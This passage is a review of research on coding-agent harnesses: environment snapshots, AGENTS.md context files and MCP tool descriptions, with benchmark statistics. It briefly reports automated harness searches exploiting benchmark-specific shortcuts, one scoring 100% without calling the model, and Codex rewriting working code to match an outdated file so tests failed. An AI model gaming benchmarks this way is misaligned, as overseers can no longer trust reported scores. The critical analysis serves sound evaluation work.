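The snapshot harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven of the 89 tasks. The added information may not explain all seven, because an unchanged harness would also do better on some tasks the second time. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran unchanged coding agents on 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, and the typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of them. At that rate, a single rerun of 89 tasks would change about twelve outcomes, perhaps six of them for the better. Lee and colleagues do not count the tasks on which the snapshot harness did worse.

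The baseline is also weak because its 74.7% score comes from the public leaderboard, so a different team ran Terminus-KIRA at a different time, possibly on different machines. Differences in computing resources alone can change scores by more than the snapshot did. According to the summary in ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allocations of computing resources and found a six-point difference in scores between the largest and smallest. The date of a run can also affect its score, because the benchmark's tasks and the outside resources they use can change. In May 2026 the benchmark's own team announced that 28 of the 89 tasks had faults. Terminal-Bench (2026) lists nine tasks that relied on outside resources that had changed since release, eight that gave some valid solutions too little time or computing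 power, and others whose instructions did not match their tests, including one that specified a PostgreSQL query but tested for Spark SQL. Fixing the faults raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by about 12 points, seven times the snapshot's gain with the same model.

Lee and colleagues also chose the harness on the same tasks that produced the final score. They defend this as normal practice on Terminal-Bench, which they treat as a hard public problem to solve, and say that setting tasks aside would have left too little signal for the search. They checked the winning harness for text copied from specific tasks, and the snapshot is general enough that memorised answers are little worry. But the score is still biased upward because they picked the best of several noisy candidates, and inspecting the code cannot correct for that. Holding some tasks back, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous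 Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* does, would have avoided this bias. Lee and colleagues did keep the test problems separate in their other two experiments, on text classification and olympiad mathematics, and the search found harnesses that beat the existing ones in both.

### Saved steps and short deadlines

The proposed explanation is that the snapshot saves an agent the two to four steps it would otherwise spend finding out what is installed. When time is short, those steps could determine whether the agent completes the task. Lee and colleagues note that the seven improved tasks needed unusual software, such as bioinformatics libraries, rendering programs, chess engines and cryptographic tools. The two largest gains were on the protein-assembly and path-tracing tasks.

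This fits the tasks only loosely. The snapshot covers general programming languages and package managers, but not whether the machine has a chess engine. An agent would still have to check for one, though it would know from the start that it could try installing one with apt-get.

The mechanism agrees with the formula for V. An agent almost always finds out which version of Python it has, so *q* is close to one and V reduces to roughly *c*, the loss in pass rate caused by the search. That loss depends on the deadline. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that switching OpenAI models from the company's Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered scores by up to 29.9 points on the corrected tasks, and that the gap closed when agents had a larger budget for each task. Some of the score differences between harnesses on this benchmark therefore come from speed, and a snapshot that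 saves a few steps could help for the same reason.

If so, its value should fall as deadlines become looser. Terminal-Bench has since moved to version 4.0, which gives every task eight hours, and its developers report that leading models now rarely or never run out of time. With that much time, saving three steps would seldom turn a failure into a pass, though it would still make the agent slightly faster and cheaper.

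### Seven changes at LangChain

A month before the Meta-Harness paper, LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents, published a much larger gain on the same benchmark. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that the score of the company's coding agent rose from 52.8% to 66.5% with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex, a gain of 13.7 points, or about twelve tasks. Trivedy concludes that agents direct themselves better the more they know about their environment, their constraints and how their work will be judged.

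The new harness does supply such information, along with several other things.

| Change | How it works | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Directory map | At the start, the harness lists the current folder and those around it, and looks for tools such as Python | Environment information |
| Time warnings | The harness tells the agent when to finish building and start checking | Information about limits |
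| Notice of automated tests | The prompt explains that programs will test the work, so the agent must follow file paths exactly | Information about scoring, with advice |
| Working routine | The prompt tells the agent to plan, build, test and fix | Procedure |
| Check before finishing | When the agent tries to stop, the harness sends it back to compare its work with the task | Procedure, enforced by code |
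| Loop detection | After many edits to the same file, the harness suggests a different approach | Feedback on its own behaviour |
| Reasoning settings | The model reasons most at the beginning and end of a task and less in the middle | Computing effort |

Only the first row corresponds to the snapshot, and Trivedy gives no score for it alone. In the post's summary, Trivedy credits self-checking and studying records of past runs. In those records, agents most often failed by writing a solution, rereading the code, deciding that it looked fine and stopping without testing anything, which a list of installed software would not have changed. Other researchers have tested budget information by itself, and their experiments are better evidence on the time warnings.

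The reasoning settings are the biggest obstacle to working out how much each change contributed to the gain. GPT-5.2-Codex has four levels of reasoning effort. The agent scored 53.9% when it ran at the highest level throughout, because it kept running out of time. It scored 63.6% at the next level down and 66.5% with the mixture in the table. Lowering the reasoning effort by one level therefore raised the score by 9.7 points, or nearly nine tasks, without giving the agent any new information about the environment.

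The post does not state which level produced the original 52.8%. The text implies that the two single-level scores come from the improved harness. On that assumption, all the other changes together added 1.1 points, or one task, if the original agent also ran at the highest level, and 10.8 points if it ran one level lower. The published figures are consistent with either case, and with almost any value for the directory map in between.

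LangChain had agents analyse failures on Terminal-Bench to find improvements, then scored the result on the same benchmark, so the gain may partly reflect tuning to those tasks. Trivedy warns against changes that suit only one task but reports no held-out tasks. The post also gives no error margins, though a gain of twelve tasks is probably too large to be luck alone. The result is good evidence that a team can improve an agent a lot by working on its harness, but very weak evidence about the effect of any particular item in the table.

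### What Lin and colleagues' components contained

*Agentic Harness Engineering* is more helpful on this point because it tests components one at a time. Besides the written lessons, the shell tool and the system prompt, Lin and colleagues tested a hook that makes the agent check its work once before finishing. The hook alone added 2.2 points.

The separate gains from the lessons, the tool and the hook add up to 11.1 points, but the whole harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues think the parts interfered with each other, since the lessons, the hook and the prompt all push the agent towards more checking. On the 30 hardest tasks, the lessons alone raised the pass rate from 51.7% to 63.3%, while the full harness reached only 53.3%. That ten-point difference is equivalent to three tasks, so it is weak evidence at most.

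None of these parts is an environment snapshot. The shell tool comes closest, but it gives hints from nearby files while the agent is working. The lessons cover things like leaving a margin on performance targets and packaging source code correctly. Lin and colleagues also extended the time limit to an hour per task, which would tend to make saving a few steps at the start less valuable.

In each round of the study, the agent that edited the harness predicted which tasks its changes would fix and which they might break. It anticipated 51.4% of the tasks that improved but only 11.1% of those that got worse, against 5.4% for random guessing. The agent in the Meta-Harness search had also expected its snapshot to help without putting already-passing tasks at risk, and this result suggests that such expectations can't replace a count of the tasks that got worse.

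### Harnesses with and without a file list

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) offers something like a natural experiment. Vats and Golev ran two models in three public harnesses on 50 of the 400 tasks in Terminal-Bench Pro, which is separate from Terminal-Bench. Goose puts a list of the project's files in the prompt before the agent starts, while OpenCode loads no context in advance. OpenHands-SDK can hand parts of a task to sub-agents and includes explicit checking steps.

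| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Average turns (Qwen, MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 18.0, 25.3 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 21.7, 27.5 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 26.0, 24.2 |

Goose passed no more tasks than the others. With MiniMax, it trailed OpenCode by eight points, its largest deficit (95% interval −18 to 0). Goose stopped after 40 turns, a limit OpenCode did not have, and eight of Goose's MiniMax runs failed for that reason.

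It finished in two to four fewer turns than OpenCode with each model, the same saving that Lee and colleagues describe. The match is suggestive, but the harnesses differ in their tools, their handling of history and much else. OpenHands-SDK also used fewer turns than either of them when run with MiniMax.

The study's best-known result is that OpenCode used roughly 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task solved, about 1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen. This ratio may be a poor guide to how many tokens a file list saves, because Goose's total may leave out most of what the model read. Goose reports a single total, without separating input from output, and 28,000 tokens per solved task works out at about 13,500 per attempt and only 750 per turn. An agent normally resends its instructions and its whole history at every turn, and those alone should come to far more than 750 tokens.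 Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible contributor but regard the ratio as robust. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose totals come from the same kind of record, differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

Liu and Han's newer comparison has the control that this one lacks. They reran the same model in the same harness and used the variation between runs as a baseline. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, mainly on SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent the least. Yet across four models and more than 400 tasks, their pass rates differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

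Some pairings were exceptions. OpenCode trailed by eight to nine points with one Qwen model, whose answers it cut short, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. Given the overall result, the extra standing text in a large commercial harness, which includes far more than environment facts, is still unlikely to add many points for a typical current model on this kind of work. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a gap of a dozen points only about half the time. Terminal-Bench has twice as many tasks, still far too few to detect a difference of two points reliably.

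### Tests since March 2026

No later study appears to have run Terminus-KIRA with and without the snapshot under the same conditions, although the code is public and the change is small. Researchers have focused on whether automatically discovered harnesses work well in other settings.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, ran the Meta-Harness search and two similar methods, including Lin and colleagues', on four other benchmarks. They compared each new harness with two controls: the original harness given as much computation as the new one used, and the new harness with any detected shortcuts switched off. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, benchmark-specific shortcuts explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation explained 14%. In an extreme case, the search produced a 503-line program that scored 100% on simulated household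 tasks without ever calling the language model.

The results were better on SWE-bench, the closest of the four to Terminal-Bench. The Meta-Harness search raised the scores of four Qwen models by 8 to 33 points on the tuning tasks, and shortcuts explained little of the gain. But two of the four new harnesses did worse than the original on tasks held back from the search, even though Ding and colleagues had detected no shortcuts in either. *TransHarness* (2026) reports a similar reversal, with Meta-Harness gaining 2.0 points on its tuning tasks and losing 4.1 on DeepSWE, another benchmark. These studies test the search method, not the snapshot itself, but they give a reason to discount a 1.7-point gain that a search of this kind produced on its own tuning tasks.

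Telling an agent to explore its environment more carefully may work as well as giving it a snapshot. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), which mainly studies solutions planted in agents' containers, found that telling the open model gpt-oss-120b to explore and to investigate every file it found raised its Terminal-Bench score from 40.0% to 44.5%. The instruction included no facts about the machine, so the gain suggests that agents sometimes fail to collect information they could easily get. The gain is not directly comparable with the snapshot's because gpt-oss-120b is weaker than Opus 4.6. Collecting more information does not reliably help, however. In *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026), agents studied an environment before receiving any tasks, and the number of files and tools they examined did not by itself determine how well they did afterwards.

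Facts that an agent cannot easily observe seem to matter more. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) tested agents in workflows where an action can have side effects that the tool's response does not reveal. The harness stored verified rules about these effects and supplied them while the agent worked. When the researchers removed the harness's components one at a time, removing the stored rules hurt performance the most. Without those rules, an agent can break a constraint and see no sign of it. A missing snapshot is easier to make up for, since the agent can check its Python version with one command.

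## Repository context files such as AGENTS.md

A program can collect the facts in the environment snapshot in seconds. Developers also write facts about their projects by hand, in a text file kept with the code for agents to read. Most coding agents look for a file named AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md. Several teams have run the same agent on the same tasks with and without such a context file.

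### What the files contain and how agents load them

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) contains an example file for a TypeScript project. The file lists the commands that install, start and test the project, specifies how to import code, and includes instructions to run single tests instead of the full suite to save time. Even this short file mixes facts, a rule and a procedure, so an experiment that adds or removes the whole file can't separate their effects.

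*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 repository context files and labelled a sample of 332 by hand. About 76% of the sample explained how to run tests, 71% explained how to write the code, and 68% described the project's architecture, but only 15% covered security. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) used language models to classify individual statements. In an average project, 53% of the statements were rules, 30% were descriptions, and the rest were references such as commands and pointers to other documents.

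Zarzycki also found that, in October 2026, 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their main folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median file length was 818 words.

An agent receives the context file without having to find or open it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md just after the system prompt, with a note telling the model to follow it exactly. Codex inserts AGENTS.md in a similar message. The file therefore has the standing of a user's instruction and adds to the text the model has to process from the start, whereas the project's code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file with a tool.

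Many agents have a command, usually /init, that makes the agent inspect the project and write a first version of the file. Zarzycki found traces of these commands in 15.8% of the projects that had files, but the true share is probably higher because some agents leave no recognisable trace. A generated file can contain only what the agent could find in the project or already knew from training, while a developer can add facts that aren't in the project, such as an unwritten team policy.

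### Four agents with and without a file

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the broadest controlled test, using four combinations of agent and model. None of the projects in SWE-bench contained a context file written by developers, so they built a second benchmark, CTXBENCH, from 12 less well-known Python projects that did. They narrowed 5,694 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 138 tasks. Many of the pull requests had vague descriptions and no tests, so a coding agent wrote both. The researchers then checked every task and loosened the tests for 25 of them.

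Each agent attempted every task three times: once with no context file, once with a file generated using the agent's own recommended command, and once with the developers' file. These are the pass rates on CTXBENCH.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
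| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Generated context files lowered the average pass rate by 2 points on CTXBENCH and by 0.5 points on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.37 and 0.87).

Context files written by developers raised the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points. If the files had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five (p = 0.21). The corresponding 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to +6 points, so the result is compatible with either no gain or a useful one. With the files, agents solved a net 13 more tasks in 552 attempts, and Qwen3-30B, the weakest model, accounts for 11 of the 13. Claude Code solved four fewer tasks with the files than without them. Context files may therefore help weaker models more, as SWE-agent's interface does, but even Qwen3-30B's gain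 is only slightly more than one standard error, assuming the runs are independent.

Pass rates were also 4.2 percentage points higher with developers' files than with generated ones, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 7%. Of the four differences in pass rates tested, this is the only significant one (p = 0.038), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for four tests.

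The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised it by an average of 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH. Developers' files raised it by about 19%. The paper's text gives 19% as the maximum, but its cost table shows it is the average across the four agents. GPT-5.2's cost rose by over 40%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

CTXBENCH may understate the value of a context file, because its machine-written task descriptions are unusually precise. A developer who types one vague sentence leaves the agent with more to find out. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote SWE-bench descriptions in the CTXBENCH style, pass rates rose by about 15 points. But generated context files didn't clearly help with the original, less precise SWE-bench descriptions either.

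### What the agents did with the files

Records of the agents' runs rule out the explanation that they ignored the files. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. They used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task on average when a file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. Agents with a file also ran more tests, searched more and read more of the code, and GPT-5.2 produced 14% to 22% more reasoning text.

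The overviews of the code were less useful. All of Sonnet 4.5's generated files contained one, as did eight of the 12 developers' files. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file changed in the real fix. No agent reached such a file meaningfully sooner with a context file. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it ran commands to find the context file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the text was already in its prompt.

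In this direct measurement, discoverable information had a value near zero. Agents reached at least one of the right files in 97% of runs, so *q* in the formula for V is close to one, and an overview of the folders did not shorten the search.

Another experiment in the paper casts some doubt on this. The researchers removed one type of content at a time from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the overview, its pass rate on CTXBENCH fell from 68.1% to 62.3%, or eight tasks (p = 0.15), while on SWE-bench Lite it barely changed. The drop could easily be chance, but an overview might also help an agent write a better fix after it has found the right place. Removing the instructions about testing cut the cost by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in the pass rate on either.

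### With the other documentation removed

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeat a project's existing documentation. To check, they generated the files as before and then deleted the rest of the documentation, including all other Markdown files, the example code and the docs folder. They then ran three of the agents on CTXBENCH again, leaving out Claude Code to save money.

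With the documentation deleted, generated files raised the pass rate by an average of 2.7 points and did better than the developers' files. This fits the suspicion, since deleting it lowers *q*.

The evidence is thin, though. A gain of 2.7 points is about 11 more tasks solved in 414 attempts, and the paper gives no p-value. The gain's small size suggests that the agents worked out most of what they needed from the code, even without documentation.

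### Skill and knowledge

Prakhar Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026) tested newer models on far fewer tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 plus two more. Each agent worked with no context file, with the developers' whole file in its prompt, or with a folder of wiki pages it could choose to consult. Khatri ran each combination three times, for 288 scored runs.

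| Condition | Claude Code, passes out of 45 | Codex, passes out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 24 (53.3%) | 30 (58.8%) |
| Whole file in the prompt | 25 (55.6%) | 29 (56.9%) |
| Wiki pages | 25 (55.6%) | 27 (52.9%) |

The differences are tiny, but a study of this size would miss most real effects. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true effect of 30 points, and that detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. On most tasks the agent either always passed or always failed, so a context file could change the result on only a few. The finding agrees with that of Gloaguen and colleagues but adds little evidence, especially since opshin, one of Khatri's three projects, is also in CTXBENCH.

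Khatri's examination of near misses is more informative. These are runs in which the agent's code failed one to four of the hidden tests, and one extra fact would be most likely to fix failures of this kind. In one, the agent wrote an entire optimisation step for opshin, a compiler, but made a logical mistake in it. In another, it had learned from the code which arguments to reject but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents failed because they lacked skill rather than knowledge.

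One of the four cases Khatri describes doesn't fit this conclusion well. The task, in a software kit for Google's Firebase service, was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that renewed the token only after a request had failed. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but a single line in the context file stating that the project renews tokens in advance would probably have led the agent to the right design. Whether such a failure comes from missing skill or missing knowledge depends partly on what the developers wrote down.

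Khatri then reran two of these tasks under all three conditions with both agents, 36 runs in total, to test whether the real files could turn a near miss into a pass. Codex failed every time. Claude Code passed the Firebase task in two of three runs without a file, one of three with the file, and none with the wiki. The files didn't help on these tasks, but Khatri hadn't added the missing line about tokens, so the experiment can't show whether a better file would have.

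The files did change how one agent, Claude Code, worked. Opshin's context file warns that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times with the same text as a wiki page. The average attempt shortened from about 45 minutes to 34, but the pass rate did not change measurably.

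This is a plausible example of a fact that an agent can discover only by spending a lot of time, since the simplest way to learn that the tests are slow is to run them. But the count covers four tasks, the number of full runs did not fall on one of them, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.25). Khatri noticed the difference only after looking through the results, and Codex showed no such saving.

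### Shorter runs

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files reduce an agent's run time and output. They had Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex recreate each of 124 small pull requests from ten projects with and without the project's AGENTS.md. Each pull request changed at most 100 lines in at most five files. With AGENTS.md, the median run time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%), and the median number of output tokens, the text the model writes, fell by 16.6%. Both differences are statistically significant. On average, time and output each fell by about 20%, so the runs were probably faster because the model wrote less, not because the company's servers were less busy.

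The cost savings would be smaller. A run used about 60 times as many input tokens as output tokens, and the median total token count rose by 1.3%.

Lulla and colleagues give good evidence that runs were shorter, but they did not measure whether the changes were correct. They looked at 50 tasks to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, which excludes empty answers but not wrong ones. An agent can also finish sooner because it checks its work less, so the shorter runs are not evidence that it succeeded more often.

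These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that context files made agents take more steps. Their tests included OpenAI's Codex, with the closely related GPT-5.2, and its steps per task on CTXBENCH rose from 12.1 to 13.6 with the developers' file. This counts against Khatri's suggestion that the two studies disagree because one tested OpenAI's agent and the other Anthropic's. Task size is not an obvious explanation either, since the real fixes in CTXBENCH change only 2.5 files on average. Lulla and colleagues selected files that covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project, so better files may explain part of the difference. In Khatri's own runs with Codex, time and output stayed within 4% across all conditions. The saving is real for the projects that Lulla and colleagues chose, but it does not seem to be general.

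### Documentation newer than the model

By far the largest reported gain comes from Vercel, the company behind the website framework Next.js. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, a Vercel post from early 2026, describes tests on functions that were new in Next.js 16 and that the models had not seen in training. Models often wrote code for older versions of Next.js instead.

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
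|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| A documentation skill it could choose to load | 53% |
| The same skill, with instructions in AGENTS.md to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The index was an eight-kilobyte list of documentation files saved in the project, with an instruction to consult them instead of relying on training. It didn't explain the new functions, so the agent had to open the right file and read it.

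The post doesn't state the number of tasks, but every pass rate in it matches a whole number out of 19, which suggests 19 tasks or a multiple of that. If there were 19, the index turned nine failures into passes and no passes into failures. If the index had no effect, the probability of all nine changes going the same way would be one in 256, so luck is an unlikely explanation even for such a small test.

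A better reason for caution is that Vercel makes the framework and wrote the tasks, and it rewrote them partway through to focus on functions missing from the models' training. This fairly tests whether documentation helps where models need it most, but an average website project would show a smaller gain. Vercel also says that it used retries to reduce random variation, but doesn't explain how they counted towards the score. It added the index together with new files and a new instruction, so the 47-point gain reflects the combined effect of all three. Much of the benefit is knowledge of a framework, which is situational context only in that the agent learns which version it is working with and where to find the documentation.

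Next.js has included an AGENTS.md file in new projects by default since version 16.2. In a few sentences, the default text warns the agent that this version may differ from the model's training data and gives the location of the documentation, which now comes with the software.

### Facts that agents can't find or don't look for

These studies suggest that a context file raises the pass rate only when it supplies facts that are in neither the repository nor the model's training data. The results roughly fit this explanation.

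| Context file | Facts elsewhere in the project? | Facts in training? | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, SWE-bench Lite | Yes | Often | −0.5 points |
| Generated, CTXBENCH | Yes | Less often | −2 points |
| Developers', CTXBENCH | Partly | Less often | +2.4 points |
| Generated, CTXBENCH without other documentation | Only in the code | Less often | +2.7 points |
| Vercel's index | Not as documentation | No | +47 points |

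Only the last result is clearly larger than chance would produce, and it comes from a different test with different tasks, run by a company with a stake in the outcome. The results in the first four rows can't be ranked against each other.

A more direct check also gave no support for the idea that a model's training can take the place of a context file. If it could, files should help more on tasks that are newer than the model. Gloaguen and colleagues divided the CTXBENCH tasks at each model's training cutoff and found no consistent difference in how much the files helped. This test is weak because a new task may belong to an old project that the model knows well, and because for most of the models fewer than a fifth of the tasks were older than the cutoff.

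Some results contradict the strict version of the explanation. In Vercel's second condition, the agent could load the documentation through a skill, but it scored no better than with no documentation. In 56% of cases it never loaded the skill. A model trained on an older version of Next.js has no obvious indication that its information is out of date. The useful information here was that the agent needed to look something up, and two or three sentences can supply that even when every other fact is already in the project.

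*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) is a further counterexample. It reports that agents given guidance refined by a probing procedure had a higher success rate on SWE-bench Verified than both agents with no guidance and agents with a fixed knowledge base. Agents attempted all 500 tasks four times in each condition, and both differences are significant (p < 0.001). Many of the tasks come from Django, which models know well, so a context file can evidently help even on a familiar project if someone works out which guidance agents need.

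Part of any measured gain from context files may come from making the agent more careful in general, rather than from the facts the files contain. Zarzycki cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which random rules helped agents as much as carefully chosen ones.

A weaker explanation fits all of this better, namely that a file is valuable when it supplies a fact the agent would otherwise fail to use, either because it can't find the fact or because nothing prompts it to look. In the formula for V, both cases mean a low *q*. A warning that the framework has changed meets this condition, but an overview of folders doesn't, since agents explore folders anyway.

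Hidden tests also miss much of what developers want from these files. A team may require a certain format for commit messages or a test plan with every pull request, and an agent that ignores such rules can still pass every test. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured how well Claude Code followed one such rule, a context-file instruction to begin every function with a particular comment, across 1,650 sessions. Without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions contained the comment. An agent cannot guess such a rule, so the file's value to a team that cares about the rule is roughly the share of cases in which the agent follows it. Within a session, the odds that the agent followed the rule fell by about 6% with each additional function it wrote.

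### Outdated and contradictory files

Advice on writing context files usually warns against length, repetition and contradiction. Dos Santos and colleagues gathered six such faults from 14 articles and guides, checked the context files of 100 popular projects for them, and found at least one fault in 91. Of these files, 58 included style rules that automatic tools already enforce, 42 had 200 lines or more, and 16 contained contradictory instructions, in one case naming two different folders for new components.

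It is less certain whether these faults affect agents, because dos Santos and colleagues did not measure this. Gloaguen and colleagues found no relation between a file's length and the pass rate. McMillan varied the length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction around within the file, and added a second file that directly contradicted it. None of these changes had a detectable effect on how often the agent wrote the comment. The instruction was extremely simple, though, and the changes might have more effect on harder ones.

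Outdated information has a much clearer effect. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the context file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, a file might specify print for progress messages when the code had moved to a logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

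Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file's outdated rules and the existing code in 79 of its 80 runs, but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those, giving Codex an overall pass rate of 78.8%. Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's own settings telling agents to follow the existing code whenever the documentation disagreed with it. Codex stopped rewriting code, and its pass rate rose to 100%. There was no condition without a file, but every failure came from a rewrite that followed the outdated rules, so those rules lowered Codex's pass rate by around 21 points.

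Real files are much more accurate than these. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared 41,090 statements about where files and folders are with the code of 3,346 projects. They estimate that only 2.2% were wrong, against 3.5% in README files, which are written for people. Wrong paths are therefore unlikely to explain why context files failed to raise pass rates in the main experiments. However, *Codified Context* (2026), an account of one large project, reports at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

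Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 of them and found that existing code broke 33 (18%) on the day the developers wrote them. Many of these rules described a design that the team wanted but did not have. This is a problem for Xu and Wu's remedy, which assumes that the code is right and the file is out of date. If a team wrote a rule because it was moving away from an old design, an agent given the extra sentence would copy the old design into its new code.

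## Tool descriptions and how tools are presented

Unlike a context file, which covers a project, a tool description covers one action an agent can take. It describes what the tool does, which inputs it needs and what it returns. The tool's code often runs on another company's server, where the agent can't read it, so the description may be the agent's only information about the tool before the first call. The agent can also learn by calling the tool, if the response shows when something has gone wrong.

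### One description, line by line

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss a tool that fetches past share prices from Yahoo Finance. A full description of it, based on their account, could look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | get_historical_stock_prices |
| Purpose | Returns a stock's past prices and trading volume |
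| Parameters | ticker: the stock's symbol, such as AAPL; start_date and end_date: dates written as yyyy-mm-dd; interval: the time between prices, one day by default |
| Limits | Prices stop the day before end_date. If both dates are the same, the tool returns nothing. |
| Example | ticker CRM, start_date 2020-11-01, end_date 2020-12-02 returns Salesforce's prices up to 1 December |

The original tool description called for either a period, such as one year, or "start and end", but it didn't list start and end as parameters or give a date format. When asked what happened to a stock last March, a model without this information picks a long period, and the tool returns a year or more of prices. The model can still answer, but it has far more text to process. Another version of the tool lists both date parameters and their format, so the model can request March alone.

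Leaving a limit out of the description causes a different problem. Suppose a user wants the price on 2 December and the description doesn't mention that the results exclude the end date. The agent enters 2 December as both dates and gets an empty response. It can tell that something is wrong and use an extra step to try a wider range. If the description wrongly stated that the end date is included, an agent asked for prices up to 2 December would receive every day except the last, with no error message, and would probably present the list as complete.

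### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting ten AI applications to twenty services used to require up to 200 separate pieces of software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a shared format that reduces this to 30, one for each application and one for each service. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since adopted it.

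A service that supports MCP runs a program called an MCP server. The harness requests a list of tools from the server, with a name, a description and an input schema (a machine-readable list of parameters and their types) for each one. It puts this list in the model's context along with the user's request. The model outputs the name of a tool and a value for each parameter, and the harness passes the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

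The harness normally resends these definitions every time it calls the model. Sadani and Kumar, citing measurements published by practitioners, put their size at 15,000 to 20,000 tokens for a typical set of four servers and about 55,000 for GitHub's full set of 93 tools. Longer descriptions are therefore justified only if they help the agent enough to outweigh the added tokens.

### Rewriting the descriptions of 202 tools

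Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers and had three language models rate each description from 1 to 5 on its purpose, guidelines for use, limits, explanation of parameters, examples and length. They call an average below 3 on any of these a "smell", a programmers' word for a sign of poor design. They found at least one smell in 97.1% of descriptions, though a description can have one just because it lacks an example. The more telling result is that 56% didn't make the tool's purpose clear. PayPal's whole description of its invoicing tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Servers run by companies did no better than those run by volunteers.

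The researchers then improved the descriptions of the 202 tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas such as finance, maps and web search. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a first version. The researchers ran each tool on at least one request that should work and one that should fail, and the model added the examples and limits they found.

| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Average steps |
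|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The paper's headline figures, a 5.85 percentage point gain in success and a 67% increase in steps, are medians across these four models.

The last row is much better evidence than the other three. To save money, Hasan and colleagues took the first three models' original scores from the benchmark's own paper, where a different team had produced them in a different setup. They ran both the original and rewritten descriptions themselves only for Qwen3-Next, which solved 36 tasks with the originals and 49 with the rewrites. They report a significance test (p = 0.02) for the median gain, but only Qwen3-Next has the task-by-task results that such a test needs. Qwen3-Next also took 26% fewer steps with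 the rewrites, so the evidence that better descriptions make agents take more steps comes entirely from comparisons between two teams' runs. Its rewritten descriptions were shorter than the other models', without examples or explanations of parameters, because the full text would not have fit in its context window.

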